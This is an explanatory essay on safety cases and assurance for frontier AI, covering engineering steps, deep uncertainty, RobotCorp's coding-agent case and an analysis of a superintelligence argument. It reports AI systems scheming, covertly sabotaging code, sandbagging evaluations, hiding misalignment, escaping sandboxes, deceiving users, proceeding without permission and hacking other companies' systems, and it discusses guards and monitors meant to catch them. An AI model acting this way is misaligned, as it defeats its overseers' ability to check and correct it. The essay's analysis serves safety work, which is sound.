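# Assurance for AI systems and institutions that do not yet exist

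## What assurance is and why an unknown future strains it

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property, usually safety, for the people who must make a stated decision about it. Aviation authorities rely on it before an aircraft enters service, as do nuclear regulators before a reactor starts up. Since about 2024, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Assurance developed around systems whose design, operators and surroundings engineers could describe in advance. Much of that description does not exist for frontier AI, and some of the most important decisions concern models nobody has trained yet.

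Assurance work usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, or top claim; the argument that the system meets it; the evidence for that argument; and the scope within which the argument holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

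Suppose a landlord wants to show that the gas boiler in a flat is safe to run this winter. Her claim is that it will not poison the tenants with carbon monoxide. Her argument is that the gas burns cleanly, that the flue carries the fumes outside, and that an alarm will wake people if either fails. Her evidence is an engineer's combustion reading, a flue inspection and a test of the alarm. The scope is this boiler, in this flat, until the next annual service, with the air vent open. If a tenant tapes over the vent in a cold week, the case no longer holds, even though every document in the landlord's file is still accurate.

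Safety belongs to a system together with its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) centre their analysis on this point in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, because the things a system can harm all lie in its environment. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. They also distinguish two independent judgements that a finished safety case should deliver. The first is how safe the system is, for example a probability of critical failure below one in a billion per hour. The second is how confident the assessor can be in that figure, for example 95%, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

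### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby give a simplified account of how engineers reach those judgements for a conventional critical system, using an aircraft's autopilot as their running example.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft around the autopilot, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the people who will operate it.
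2. They write system requirements, which state what effect the autopilot should have on that environment (holding altitude within a band, say) and leave open how it will do so.
3. In a hazard analysis they look for circumstances in which environment and requirements together could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements: constraints on behaviour, tolerable failure rates, and rules for layered protection, for instance that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
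5. They validate those requirements by checking that they remove or reduce every hazard. Fixes bring hazards of their own (a fire-suppression system can itself fail), so the process loops until the list settles.
6. They write a system specification, which describes how the autopilot will work, and report back any new hazard they come across while doing it.
7. They build the system and verify that specification and implementation satisfy the safety requirements, either by analysis beforehand or with monitors that check the system as it runs.
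8. They assemble the assurance case, which connects all of this to the top claim and gives others something to challenge before a regulator grants permission to operate.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7), even though its methods are fairly elementary, mostly code review, static analysis and testing. They trace the failures to step 5, and the problems there to steps 1 to 4 and the organisations involved. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down. Its designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

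Unlike the autopilot's developer, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether customers will use the component it sells to draft letters, sort patients by urgency or write control software. Without a known environment, the developer cannot specify the required effects, list the hazards, or write and validate safety requirements, so steps 1 to 5 all fail. Aviation still makes mistakes at these steps, even with known uses and decades of practice.

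Steps 6 and 7 fail for a different reason. A model acquires its behaviour in training, and engineers have little detailed knowledge of how it arrives at any particular output, so they can neither specify how it works nor verify it against a specification. Instead, they test it from outside with random tests, robustness checks, and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods provide very low confidence. The two problems are independent. A pedestrian detector has one known use, but engineers still cannot specify or verify how it works. Better understanding of neural networks will not repair steps 1 to 5, because a maker could understand a component perfectly and still not know what it will be used for.

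One solution is for the firm building an application to carry out the first five steps, since it knows how the model will be used, and to rely on general claims supplied by the model's developer. Another is to assume the worst, as nuclear engineers do with "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, which bound the challenges a plant must withstand. The Seoul Commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made at a summit in 2024, appear to Bloomfield and Rushby to follow the same logic. But nobody has explained how the signatories chose their worst cases, and it may be hard to list enough such events to cover the challenges AI presents. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather see detailed work on representative applications, including everyday ones, because minor risks can become intolerable when millions of copies repeat them.

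A third repair is to place a simple, strongly verified guard around the model to check its behaviour. This works well where checking a task is easier than doing it. But the guard needs a safety requirement to check against, so it depends on the steps that can't be completed when the system's uses are unknown. "Guaranteed safe" AI is a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees from a world model, a formal safety specification and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that even this approach covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. They regard the missing hazard analysis, requirements validation and overall case as the hardest parts and the most likely to fail.

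Even if all eight steps were finished, the result would go out of date. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a traditional assurance case assumes a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence, and people in charge of changes. Autonomous AI systems weaken all three assumptions. AI tools may select, summarise or even produce the evidence, and changes may come faster than anyone can revise the case by hand.

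### Risk, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Engineers have always worked with uncertainty, and much of it does not undermine the eight steps. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can calculate the odds, from uncertainty proper, where one cannot. Engineers also distinguish chance variation, which they call aleatory uncertainty, from lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Even well-designed, well-made carbon monoxide alarms sometimes fail by chance, and engineers can measure the failure rate with a large enough test. A new burner design may also have a fault that no one has thought to look for. This uncertainty is epistemic, and engineers can reduce it by studying the burner, but only if the burner exists.

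The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision do not agree on, one or more of three things: which models describe how the driving forces interact, what probabilities to assign to the main variables in those models, and how to value the possible outcomes. RAND's current introduction to the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the three parts but no longer ties them to the long term. This suits AI, where the next model may be only months away.

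Frontier AI meets every part of the definition. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that researchers disagree widely about whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the controls on them, whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and whether performance will level off before severe risks become possible. Those are disputes about the right model of the world, and AISI reports equally strong disagreement about how likely severe harm is. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a question of values that no test result can answer: how to compare a large volume of small harms, such as distress among chatbot users, with the risk of an AI-controlled chemical plant causing pollution and injury.

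The literature on such decisions places four levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance:

| Level | What planners know | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The past is a good enough guide; small adjustments to a forecast will do | When the post will arrive |
| 2 | They can put probabilities on the possible futures | Which supermarket queue to join |
| 3 | They can name a few plausible futures but cannot put odds on them | Keeping an umbrella in the car |
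| 4 | They can at best bound a wide range of futures (4a), or know only that they do not know (4b) | Choosing a profession for life |

Level 4 is deep uncertainty. A single AI project can raise questions at several levels. Ordinary statistics can answer a level 2 question, such as how often a monitor misses a known kind of attack on a current model. An assessor who uses the same statistics for a level 4 question, such as what a model two generations from now might do inside an electricity grid, is actually answering an easier question.

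Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy optimised for a best-guess forecast may fail if something unexpected happens. The Channel Tunnel between England and France is a well-known example. Most of the traffic forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994 it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. A more precise estimate of rail demand would not have helped much, because the forecasters had the wrong model of the market. A safety case for one predicted version of a future AI system can go wrong in the same way.

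### The system, its uses and its institutions

Someone trying to assure future AI does not know what the system will be, how people will use it, or what laws, firms and governments will surround it.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to continue with tasks without asking the user's permission. The company hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning (training by reward) and make later GPT-6 models from it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those later models are an example of unknown systems, because until they exist, nobody can measure which of Astra's faults they have kept. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*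 (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic access" for whether a system exists, can be observed and can be tested in time to inform the decision.

The same authors work through a case of unknown use. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people, and wants a general-purpose coding agent to write the product code. The authors expect such decisions to become increasingly common. The agent's developer did not make it for robot safety, and RobotCorp did not make the agent, so each has only part of what the eight steps require. The authors examine the risk of scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims. They were able to start from a safety argument on scheming that Google DeepMind had already published, but they report that frontier developers do not currently give customers component safety cases, which cover only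 the model and which a customer could build into a larger safety case.

Institutions are as unsettled as the technology. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In November 2026 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described agreements that give four outside evaluators access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and announced them shortly after California sued the company over its safety record. A developer whose safety case that month relied on outside scrutiny or an industry standard would be relying on arrangements that were only weeks old or did not yet exist. Barrett and colleagues are fairly hopeful about describing political systems, more than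 about describing future superintelligent ones, because analysts can model the incentives at work. Their reasoning applies better to institutions that already operate than to a body without a charter.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Safety cases were developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance had long meant following product design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases made developers responsible for arguing that their system was safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also note that some critics think safety cases create false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and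 review.

The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. AISI adopted the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and began sketching safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for a higher tier of safeguards and that Google DeepMind had written a safety case into one of its mitigation levels. AISI did not claim that full cases for much more advanced models were possible. Writing one would have required assuming the results of experiments that nobody had run.

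Buhl and colleagues published their proposal the same year. They distinguish a safety case, which concerns one system, from a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. A developer can show in a safety case that it followed its framework, but must also justify the framework by explaining why models below its capability thresholds are safe enough. The authors sketch a case for a model open to anyone with a free online account:

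- The objective is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million.
- The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm even if it tries.
- The evidence includes capability evaluations, expert consultation and reports from outside red-teamers.
- The scope contains an allowance for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and for further training up to a set amount. Once the model outgrows either allowance, the developer must write a new case.

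They offer this as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. It is still instructive, because an argument from inability can cover unknown uses. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe in any setting, nobody needs to list the settings. In 2024 AISI judged that such arguments were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. These arguments cover fewer risks as models improve. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, a developer could hardly rest a case on inability, at least for hacking. A case that relies on safeguards instead depends on the setting, so steps 1 to 5 matter again.

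OpenAI now lists safety cases among its new internal processes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. This is the company's own account of its practice. Mowshowitz, who had reviewed OpenAI's September proposal, thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice, but was unsure that even this would be enough.

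Fixing the scope remains unsolved. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed each stage of risk management and found four open problems in the opening task of setting scope and context:

- Organisations need to take in unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and most do not list misuse scenarios systematically.
- They need to draw a boundary around what they are managing. Standards ask a firm to state whether it is a producer, provider or customer of AI, but some firms are several of these at once, and a customer who retrains a model becomes a producer. No standard method exists for listing the dependencies between them.
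- Regulators sort AI systems into classes by sector or level of risk. A general-purpose model fits no single class, classes differ between jurisdictions, and companies have reason to game the definitions.
- Developers need to bring affected people into the planning, when it is often unclear who those people will be.

Ziosi and colleagues class only the boundary problem as a challenge to established risk management and attribute the other three problems to poor implementation. For misuse, that seems too generous to established risk management. By their own account, what a frontier model can do depends on prompts, the tools people connect to it and the products they build around it. Even a diligent company cannot list the misuses of a product that does not exist. Their review leaves out monitoring, which is how an organisation would notice that its scope had gone out of date. They mention methods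 made for deep uncertainty, such as testing a decision against many plausible futures, but find them largely untested for frontier AI.

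## Sorting safety claims by what can be checked

Barrett and colleagues sort safety claims about AI into four regimes by epistemic access, meaning whether anyone can observe and test the system in time for the decision. Heating systems vary in the same way. A landlord can test her boiler this afternoon, but its manufacturer can't test next year's model until the factory has built one, and nobody can test a heater that runs on a principle no engineer has tried.

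| Regime | What the evidence is about | What simplifying models carry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable system | This system: measurements, tests, operating experience | Little; engineers know how large each model's error is and where the model breaks down | The answer, within a stated tolerance |
| Existing system too open to test fully | This system under test conditions, plus similar systems and components | The step from test conditions to everything outside them | Part of the answer; the rest is a judgement with stated doubts |
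| Unbuilt system of a known kind | Predecessors, components, mature theory, engineering practice | The whole step from known systems to the new one | Only the reasoning, against precedent and theory |
| System without precedent | Analogies, historical base rates, structural and theoretical arguments | The entire account, and experts dispute the models themselves | Only the quality of the reasoning and of the process that produced agreement |

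All four regimes use simplifying models. An engineer who calculates the draught in a flue treats air as an ideal gas, which it is not, but she knows roughly how large the error is and can confirm it with a gauge in the flue. Testers of a public chatbot can measure its behaviour only on the prompts they try, so they have to rely on a model of its behaviour for all other prompts, and nobody can estimate and confirm that model's error in the same way.

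An unbuilt system cannot be measured, but Barrett and colleagues point out that there is a workable way to assess one. Licensing authorities routinely make high-stakes decisions about systems that exist only as designs. They judge whether the safety argument is reasonable in light of predecessors, component tests and mature theory. Barrett and colleagues put RobotCorp, their fictional robot maker, in this category because its safety case covers both an existing coding agent and controls that RobotCorp has yet to build.

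Barrett and colleagues also count a "next-generation system" as an unbuilt system of a known kind. For frontier AI, this needs more argument than they give. The next model will have predecessors, but licensing authorities also rely on mature theory and established practice, and frontier AI has little of either. If a training run produces an ability that no earlier model had, a claim that seemed to be an ordinary forecast was in fact about something without precedent. Much of the disagreement about future AI is over whether it is a known kind of system or an unprecedented one.

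Arguments also get longer as access gets worse. A gauge reading supports a claim about the flue in one or two steps, while a claim about an unprecedented system relies on theories and analogies that each need their own support. If an argument has ten steps, and each is 95% likely to hold given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 60% chance of holding.

### Four tests of sufficient understanding

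When a reviewer can check only the reasoning, it matters a great deal whether anyone understands it. A polished safety case can hide the fact that nobody does, especially if software wrote it. Psychologists have found that people also tend to think they know how a complex thing works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of what understanding requires. Barrett and colleagues turn that account into four tests, and a team records the results in a document called an Understanding Basis.

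To test an argument's internal coherence, assessors check that each step follows from the last. They then raise defeaters (stated reasons to doubt the argument) and judge whether the doubts that remain leave enough confidence in the top claim. They also look for simpler faults, such as a word that the safety and security teams use differently.

Tethering means tying the argument to fact. Elgin's example is a fabric swatch, which can stand for a cloth's colour and texture because it shares them. A test result supports a safety claim in the same way only if the testers measured a genuine sample of what the claim is about. Bloomfield calls a coherent account without such ties a delusion. He adds that raw data gives no understanding until someone organises it into an account.

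In its published argument on scheming, which RobotCorp hoped to reuse, Google DeepMind claimed that the model lacked the stealth and the situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to carry out covert sabotage. The evidence came from substitute tasks that were deliberately less realistic than real use. Outside reviewers led by Barrett found that these tasks only weakly supported claims about the model in deployment.

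The third test concerns what Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the purpose, and that help people understand because of what they leave out. The London Underground map, for example, distorts distances and directions so that passengers can see how the lines connect. It is true enough for choosing where to change trains but misleading for deciding whether to walk. An assessor therefore has to judge a simplification against a particular decision. Barrett and colleagues separate felicitous falsehoods from useful assumptions, which people adopt to continue reasoning and which may turn out to be true.

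The authors went through the DeepMind argument looking for felicitous falsehoods and found four candidates:

- AI stealth is like human stealth.
- Oversight works as well on AI agents as it does on people.
- Situational awareness consists of exactly three components.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four qualified. Three lacked evidence, so the team recorded them as defeaters, and later changes to RobotCorp's case had made the fourth redundant. The search was still useful because it exposed weaknesses that were presented in the argument as ordinary modelling choices.

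Assessors test external coherence by comparing the case with what people outside the project already know. They look for agreement and must explain any surprises. RobotCorp's team compared its case with British government guidance on insider risk, reasoning that a scheming agent resembles a disloyal employee. The guidance treats capability, opportunity and motivation as the precursors of malicious behaviour, but the team had written almost nothing about motivation. It had also overlooked that an agent might influence human staff or help a malicious employee become more skilled.

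A bad case can also pass tests of coherence, since people can make almost any story consistent by leaving things out. Barrett and colleagues therefore prompt assessors to look for this "pathological coherence" by asking whether someone has excluded awkward facts or smoothed away expert dissent, and whether the case holds together only because the system's boundary is drawn too tightly. Bloomfield has a related worry that people who value coherence tend to fit new events into old categories. He cites Hannah Arendt's view that understanding after a real break with the past begins when people stop trying to fit events into those categories. His paper offers little practical help with recognising such a break, beyond using defeaters to resist forced agreement.

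### The superintelligence trial

Barrett and colleagues wanted to know whether the tests would still work at the far end of the scale. They chose the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international treaty to ban the development of superintelligent AI. A team of four tried out the method on this argument and on RobotCorp over twelve weeks, with support from a team leader and from Bloomfield. The work on the book was a sketch. The team restated its case as a top claim, that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a civilisational catastrophe, and four sub-claims:

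- **Reachable.** Capability keeps growing with computing power and data, and nothing blocks current techniques from reaching superintelligence.
- **Unaligned.** Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals a system learns in training, and seeking power helps with almost any goal. The system need not hate people, because indifference is enough to kill them.
- **Overpowers.** A misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and escapes attempts to contain it.
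- **Irreversible.** Nobody can learn from the first lethal failure, and the system hides its misalignment until people have already lost control.

The top claim depends on all four sub-claims, so a critic has to refute only one. But only a great deal of doubt makes the danger small. Someone who gave each sub-claim a one-in-ten chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. RobotCorp set that same figure as its limit on the chance, over three months, of harms as small as a single death or a loss above $10 million.

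The team could sketch much of the Understanding Basis. It could state the decision (whether to sign the treaty), identify the heads of government who would make it, and describe the consequences of a mistake in either direction. It could also describe today's AI systems, but had to rely on assumptions about a future superintelligence. It supported parts of the argument with evidence. In controlled experiments, for example, trained agents pursued the wrong goal once conditions changed. Those agents were narrow systems, and researchers dispute how far the result applies to large language models.

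The sketch also showed that the book argues far less fully for two other claims a government needs when deciding on the treaty: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that it must come now. The book's framing also leaves out catastrophes that weaker systems could cause, such as through human malice or the slow erosion of institutions. When the team looked for outside agreement, it found precedents in the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon on how hard it is to make a well-founded claim that human extinction is inevitable.

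The results on felicitous falsehoods are harder to accept. The team examined four candidates:

- Capability grows with computing power and data.
- No one can inspect or list all of a system's learned goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning seek power.
- A powerful misaligned system hides its misalignment until it is confident of winning.

It accepted all four candidates in this case about a system that does not exist, with a possible defeater against the first because the trend may not continue. Yet the test rejected every candidate in the RobotCorp case, where there was some evidence to examine. These four also do not fit the authors' definition of a felicitous falsehood very well. A felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate, but people who accept the book's argument believe most of these statements are true. The statements look more like disputed assumptions, which need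 to be defended like any others.

No decision-maker took part in the trial. The full method requires a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the person responsible shows that they can explain the case, reason about it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. The team devised tests of this understanding for RobotCorp but didn't run them. One asks the decision-maker to imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and to describe what they misjudged. The team ran out of time to write a statement for the superintelligence argument. A head of government would have to defer to experts on most of that argument, and experts find it hard to show competence with a kind of system that nobody has built.

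Barrett and colleagues also did not attempt a final statement of doubt and confidence. They suspect that a team probably could not produce one, because it would be hard to dismiss all the significant defeaters. This matters less for the book than it would for a developer, because a government may reasonably act on a danger it cannot prove. A developer claiming that a superintelligence is safe would face doubts that are just as hard to dismiss, and a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

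### Moving a system into a better-known regime

According to Barrett and colleagues, good design of a system and its safety case can make even an unbuilt or unprecedented system at least partly testable. One way is to change the decision. RobotCorp's chief executive had asked whether to deploy the agent throughout the company. The team could not make a case for that, so it narrowed the use to product development. It then replaced the question with whether to pay for more controls and more evidence, where a wrong answer would cost money but hurt nobody.

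Gradual deployment follows the same reasoning. Each stage exposes a limited number of people and gives the developer new direct evidence. But it works only if the developer can recover from a misstep at one stage and if the system behaves the same way at small scale as it will at large. A system that conceals its aims until it has enough power would pass every early stage. The RobotCorp team also worried that if agents can deliberately underperform in tests, the decision to fund more evidence might be the first in an endless series, and at some point the company would have to decide while still unsure whether the system is safe.

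Engineers can also define a viability domain, a region of operation within which a system stays safe, and they often need only a few outside measurements to do so. A doctor watches a patient's temperature, breathing and heart rate without tracking every cell. Reactor operators similarly monitor flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Bloomfield and Rushby value this approach because it lets engineers model safety without understanding all the components, and no one understands all the components of a neural network.

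A guard, the simple and strongly verified checker described earlier, can then keep the system inside the domain. RobotCorp plans hard physical limits on its robots that code written by the agent cannot override, and safety monitors that do not depend on the software. Engineers can test whether the arm stops without knowing what the agent was trying to do. The question about the agent stays open, but much of the safety argument now concerns a mechanism they can test directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that assurance work has drifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should move back toward safe use.

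The benefit depends on the guard being independent of the agent. Suppose the agent issues a harmful command once in every 1,000, and the guard misses one harmful command in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, one command in a million is harmful and gets through. If the guard tends to miss the same commands that the agent gets wrong, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000, the same as with no guard. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence. RobotCorp's team found that the guard could lose its independence if the agent helps write the checking tools, because the tools may then share the agent's blind spots.

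Viability domains are easier to find for robots than for language models. The harm a robot arm can do depends on things like speed and force, which sensors can measure. It is much less clear what to measure to know that a chatbot is giving a million people sound advice, or that an agent with internet access is staying within its task. If an agent escapes its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), the measurements no longer cover what it can do, because its dealings with the outside world may have no bounds, as Barrett and colleagues note.

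Engineers use design basis events to avoid analysing separately everything that might go wrong outside a system. A reactor building, for example, could face endless combinations of crashes, floods and earthquakes. For each dimension, such as flood height, engineers choose the largest event they can justify as credible and show that the plant withstands it, so they don't need to analyse every smaller flood. Sometimes they use a distribution of events instead of a single worst case. Security engineers do the same for attackers, using what they call design basis threats.

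The method works because floods can be ranked by size, and a four-metre wave rarely does damage that a six-metre wave would not. The misuses of a language model cannot be ranked this way. A system that withstands a skilled attacker trying to steal its weights may still fail a lonely teenager looking for a friend. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that judging what is credible is difficult in any field, and the lack of a ranking helps explain why they doubt that enough events can be listed for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, also finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

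A bounding worst case looks feasible for a narrower task. RobotCorp's team assumed an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and fully knows the review process. It can spread an attack over any number of code changes. The controls must catch a set proportion of the attacks that testers plant in its place. Barrett and colleagues do not call this adversary a design basis threat, but it serves the same purpose, since controls that can stop it should also stop weaker ones. The team also assumed that the adversary cannot alter the checking environment or the records, so the argument would not cover an agent that found a way to do so.

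### Resilience beyond the design basis

The tsunami that struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was higher than the plant's designers had planned for. Any list of justified worst cases can fail in this way, so engineers also have to ask what happens when an event exceeds the design. Bloomfield and Rushby call resilience to the planned events Type 1 and resilience to everything else Type 2. Engineers usually achieve Type 1 with spare components and designs that tolerate faults. Type 2, which is harder, covers threats that someone dismissed as incredible as well as threats nobody thought of.

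Varied equipment and spare resources help a system cope with unexpected events, but they cost more and may make it worse at handling the events it was designed for. Serious failures can also occur without a broken part or an outside shock, when ordinary variations coincide and the system responds disproportionately. Bloomfield and Rushby draw on the "normal accidents" school, which attributes runaway disasters to complicated interactions and to tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Safety mechanisms should loosen these connections, but a badly designed one can add to them.

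Bloomfield and Rushby use a model with four states to show where a design puts its effort. The states are normal operation, an error, a safe or minimum-loss failure, and actual loss. Engineers can try to prevent errors, or correct an error before the service suffers. If the error escalates, they can make the system fail safely, and if it still causes a loss, they can organise the recovery. The balance of effort among these measures differs between systems, and engineers can apply the same model to each component.

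RobotCorp's plans fit this model fairly well. Automated checks and independent reviewers are meant to stop harmful code from entering the product. If some gets in and the company detects it, a take-down procedure suspends the agent and withdraws its work since the last verified version. If the code reaches a robot first, the physical limits should stop the machine from hurting anyone. The team recorded two weaknesses in the middle of this sequence. Harmful code stays in the product until someone withdraws it, and an agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. The team rated the speed problem severe and left it unresolved.

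Most developers' safety plans seem less thorough than this. For their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and government frameworks and found none that discussed guards, layered protection or related architecture. The usual remedy was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Their earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), applied their approach to systems ranging from single-purpose AI to artificial general intelligence.

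Some losses, however, are permanent. Nobody can make a leaked secret private again, and if the fourth sub-claim of the superintelligence argument is right, nobody would be left to organise a recovery. The last part of the model is useless for such harms, so all the effort has to go into the earlier transitions. If the sub-claim is right, those could also fail, because people can't correct an error that the system has hidden from them.

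### Whether confidence about unprecedented systems is earned

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers claim an understanding of future risks that they do not have. The essay appeared in 2025 in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, but it gives only its three authors' views. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect and works on better detectors, but also needs a way to avoid the mines that the detector misses. In five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, they found attempts to deal with known threats and almost nothing about unknown ones.

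They give several reasons for doubting the frameworks. A list of foreseeable risks is never complete, and the risks people can describe are not a representative sample of all risks. A test shows only the least a model can do, because better prompting or further training may bring out more, and a capable model may hide its abilities. Experiments on today's systems provide little evidence about much more capable ones. They also point out that Anthropic's policy promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, yet left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough.

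Barrett and colleagues do not discuss this essay, but their account of the regimes contains a reply to it. They think evidence remains available as uncertainty grows but changes type, from measurements of the system itself to evidence about similar systems, then to experiments on analogues and the history of comparable changes, and finally to theoretical argument. An assessor can weigh any of these. The superintelligence sketch gives the reply some support, since the team found things to weigh and discovered which parts of the argument were weak.

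That shows that people can reason carefully about a system without precedent, but not that such reasoning justifies the confidence a safety case needs. Barrett and colleagues themselves describe the evidence in this regime as "weak and contested", and say that no one can check either the answer or the argument against experience. They also stress how much more evidence engineers need for the reliability of an airliner than for everyday reliability. The critics are right that a developer could not use analogy and theory alone to show that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case.

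The critics' objection is weaker for systems of a known kind. The critics cite nuclear plants as a model of good practice, and nuclear regulators approve designs before anyone builds them. Those regulators have a deep understanding of the underlying mechanisms, which AI developers lack. The objection therefore applies to the next frontier model to the extent that theory is missing, and it would weaken if the theory improved. It is weaker still against a modest claim about a guarded system. RobotCorp can test whether a robot arm stops when it should without predicting every ability of a future agent.

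Collman and colleagues want developers to give numbers for the total risk they are creating, the reliability of their safeguards, and the risk they are willing to leave in place. They say even a guess gives others something to criticise and can improve with time. This would make disagreements easier to see. But under deep uncertainty the parties may not agree on any method for producing the number, and readers may mistake a guess for a finding once it appears in an official document. RobotCorp's team had a small version of this problem when it set its limit of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it from anything, and had to list that among the defeaters against its own case.

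The objection also applies to Collman and colleagues, who make it. They believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding, which is itself a confident claim about an unprecedented system. They can fairly answer that the burden of proof is on the builder, who has not met it if neither side can establish what such a system would do. Analogy and theory may still be enough to justify waiting or taking a small, reversible step, because those decisions require much less confidence than going ahead.

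## Safety arguments that record their own doubts

A developer who has to persuade sceptical reviewers needs an argument whose weak points they can find. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a format for such arguments, to deal with long-standing problems such as cost and delay and newer ones such as autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they observed that many steps in ordinary assurance cases are inductive, meaning that the lower claims strongly suggest the higher one but could be true while it is false. Such a step can conceal a safety flaw. They want every step to be deductive, so that anyone who accepts the lower claims has to accept the higher one. They also want developers to record in the case the doubts about an argument and what became of each one.

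### Five argument blocks

An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree with the top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves. Developers build it from five kinds of step, which the example of the landlord's boiler can illustrate.

| Block | What the step does | In the landlord's case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The boiler is safe" becomes "carbon monoxide in the bedrooms stays below a stated level until the next service" |
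| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | No fumes leak from the boiler, none leak from the flue, and none blow back in from outside |
| Substitution | Swaps a claim for one that is easier to check | "The boiler burns cleanly" rests on "the exhaust reading was low at the service" |
| Calculation | Derives a quantity in one claim from quantities in others | The level in the bedroom follows from the leak rate and the flow of fresh air |
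| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to an observation | The engineer's printout supports the claim about what the gauge read |

Evidence normally takes two of these steps to reach the argument, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. The printout first establishes what was measured, the gauge reading. A substitution then leads from that reading to the useful claim that the boiler burns cleanly. Separating the two steps helps because an engineer can read the gauge correctly while the boiler runs at half power, but the boiler may burn less cleanly at full power.

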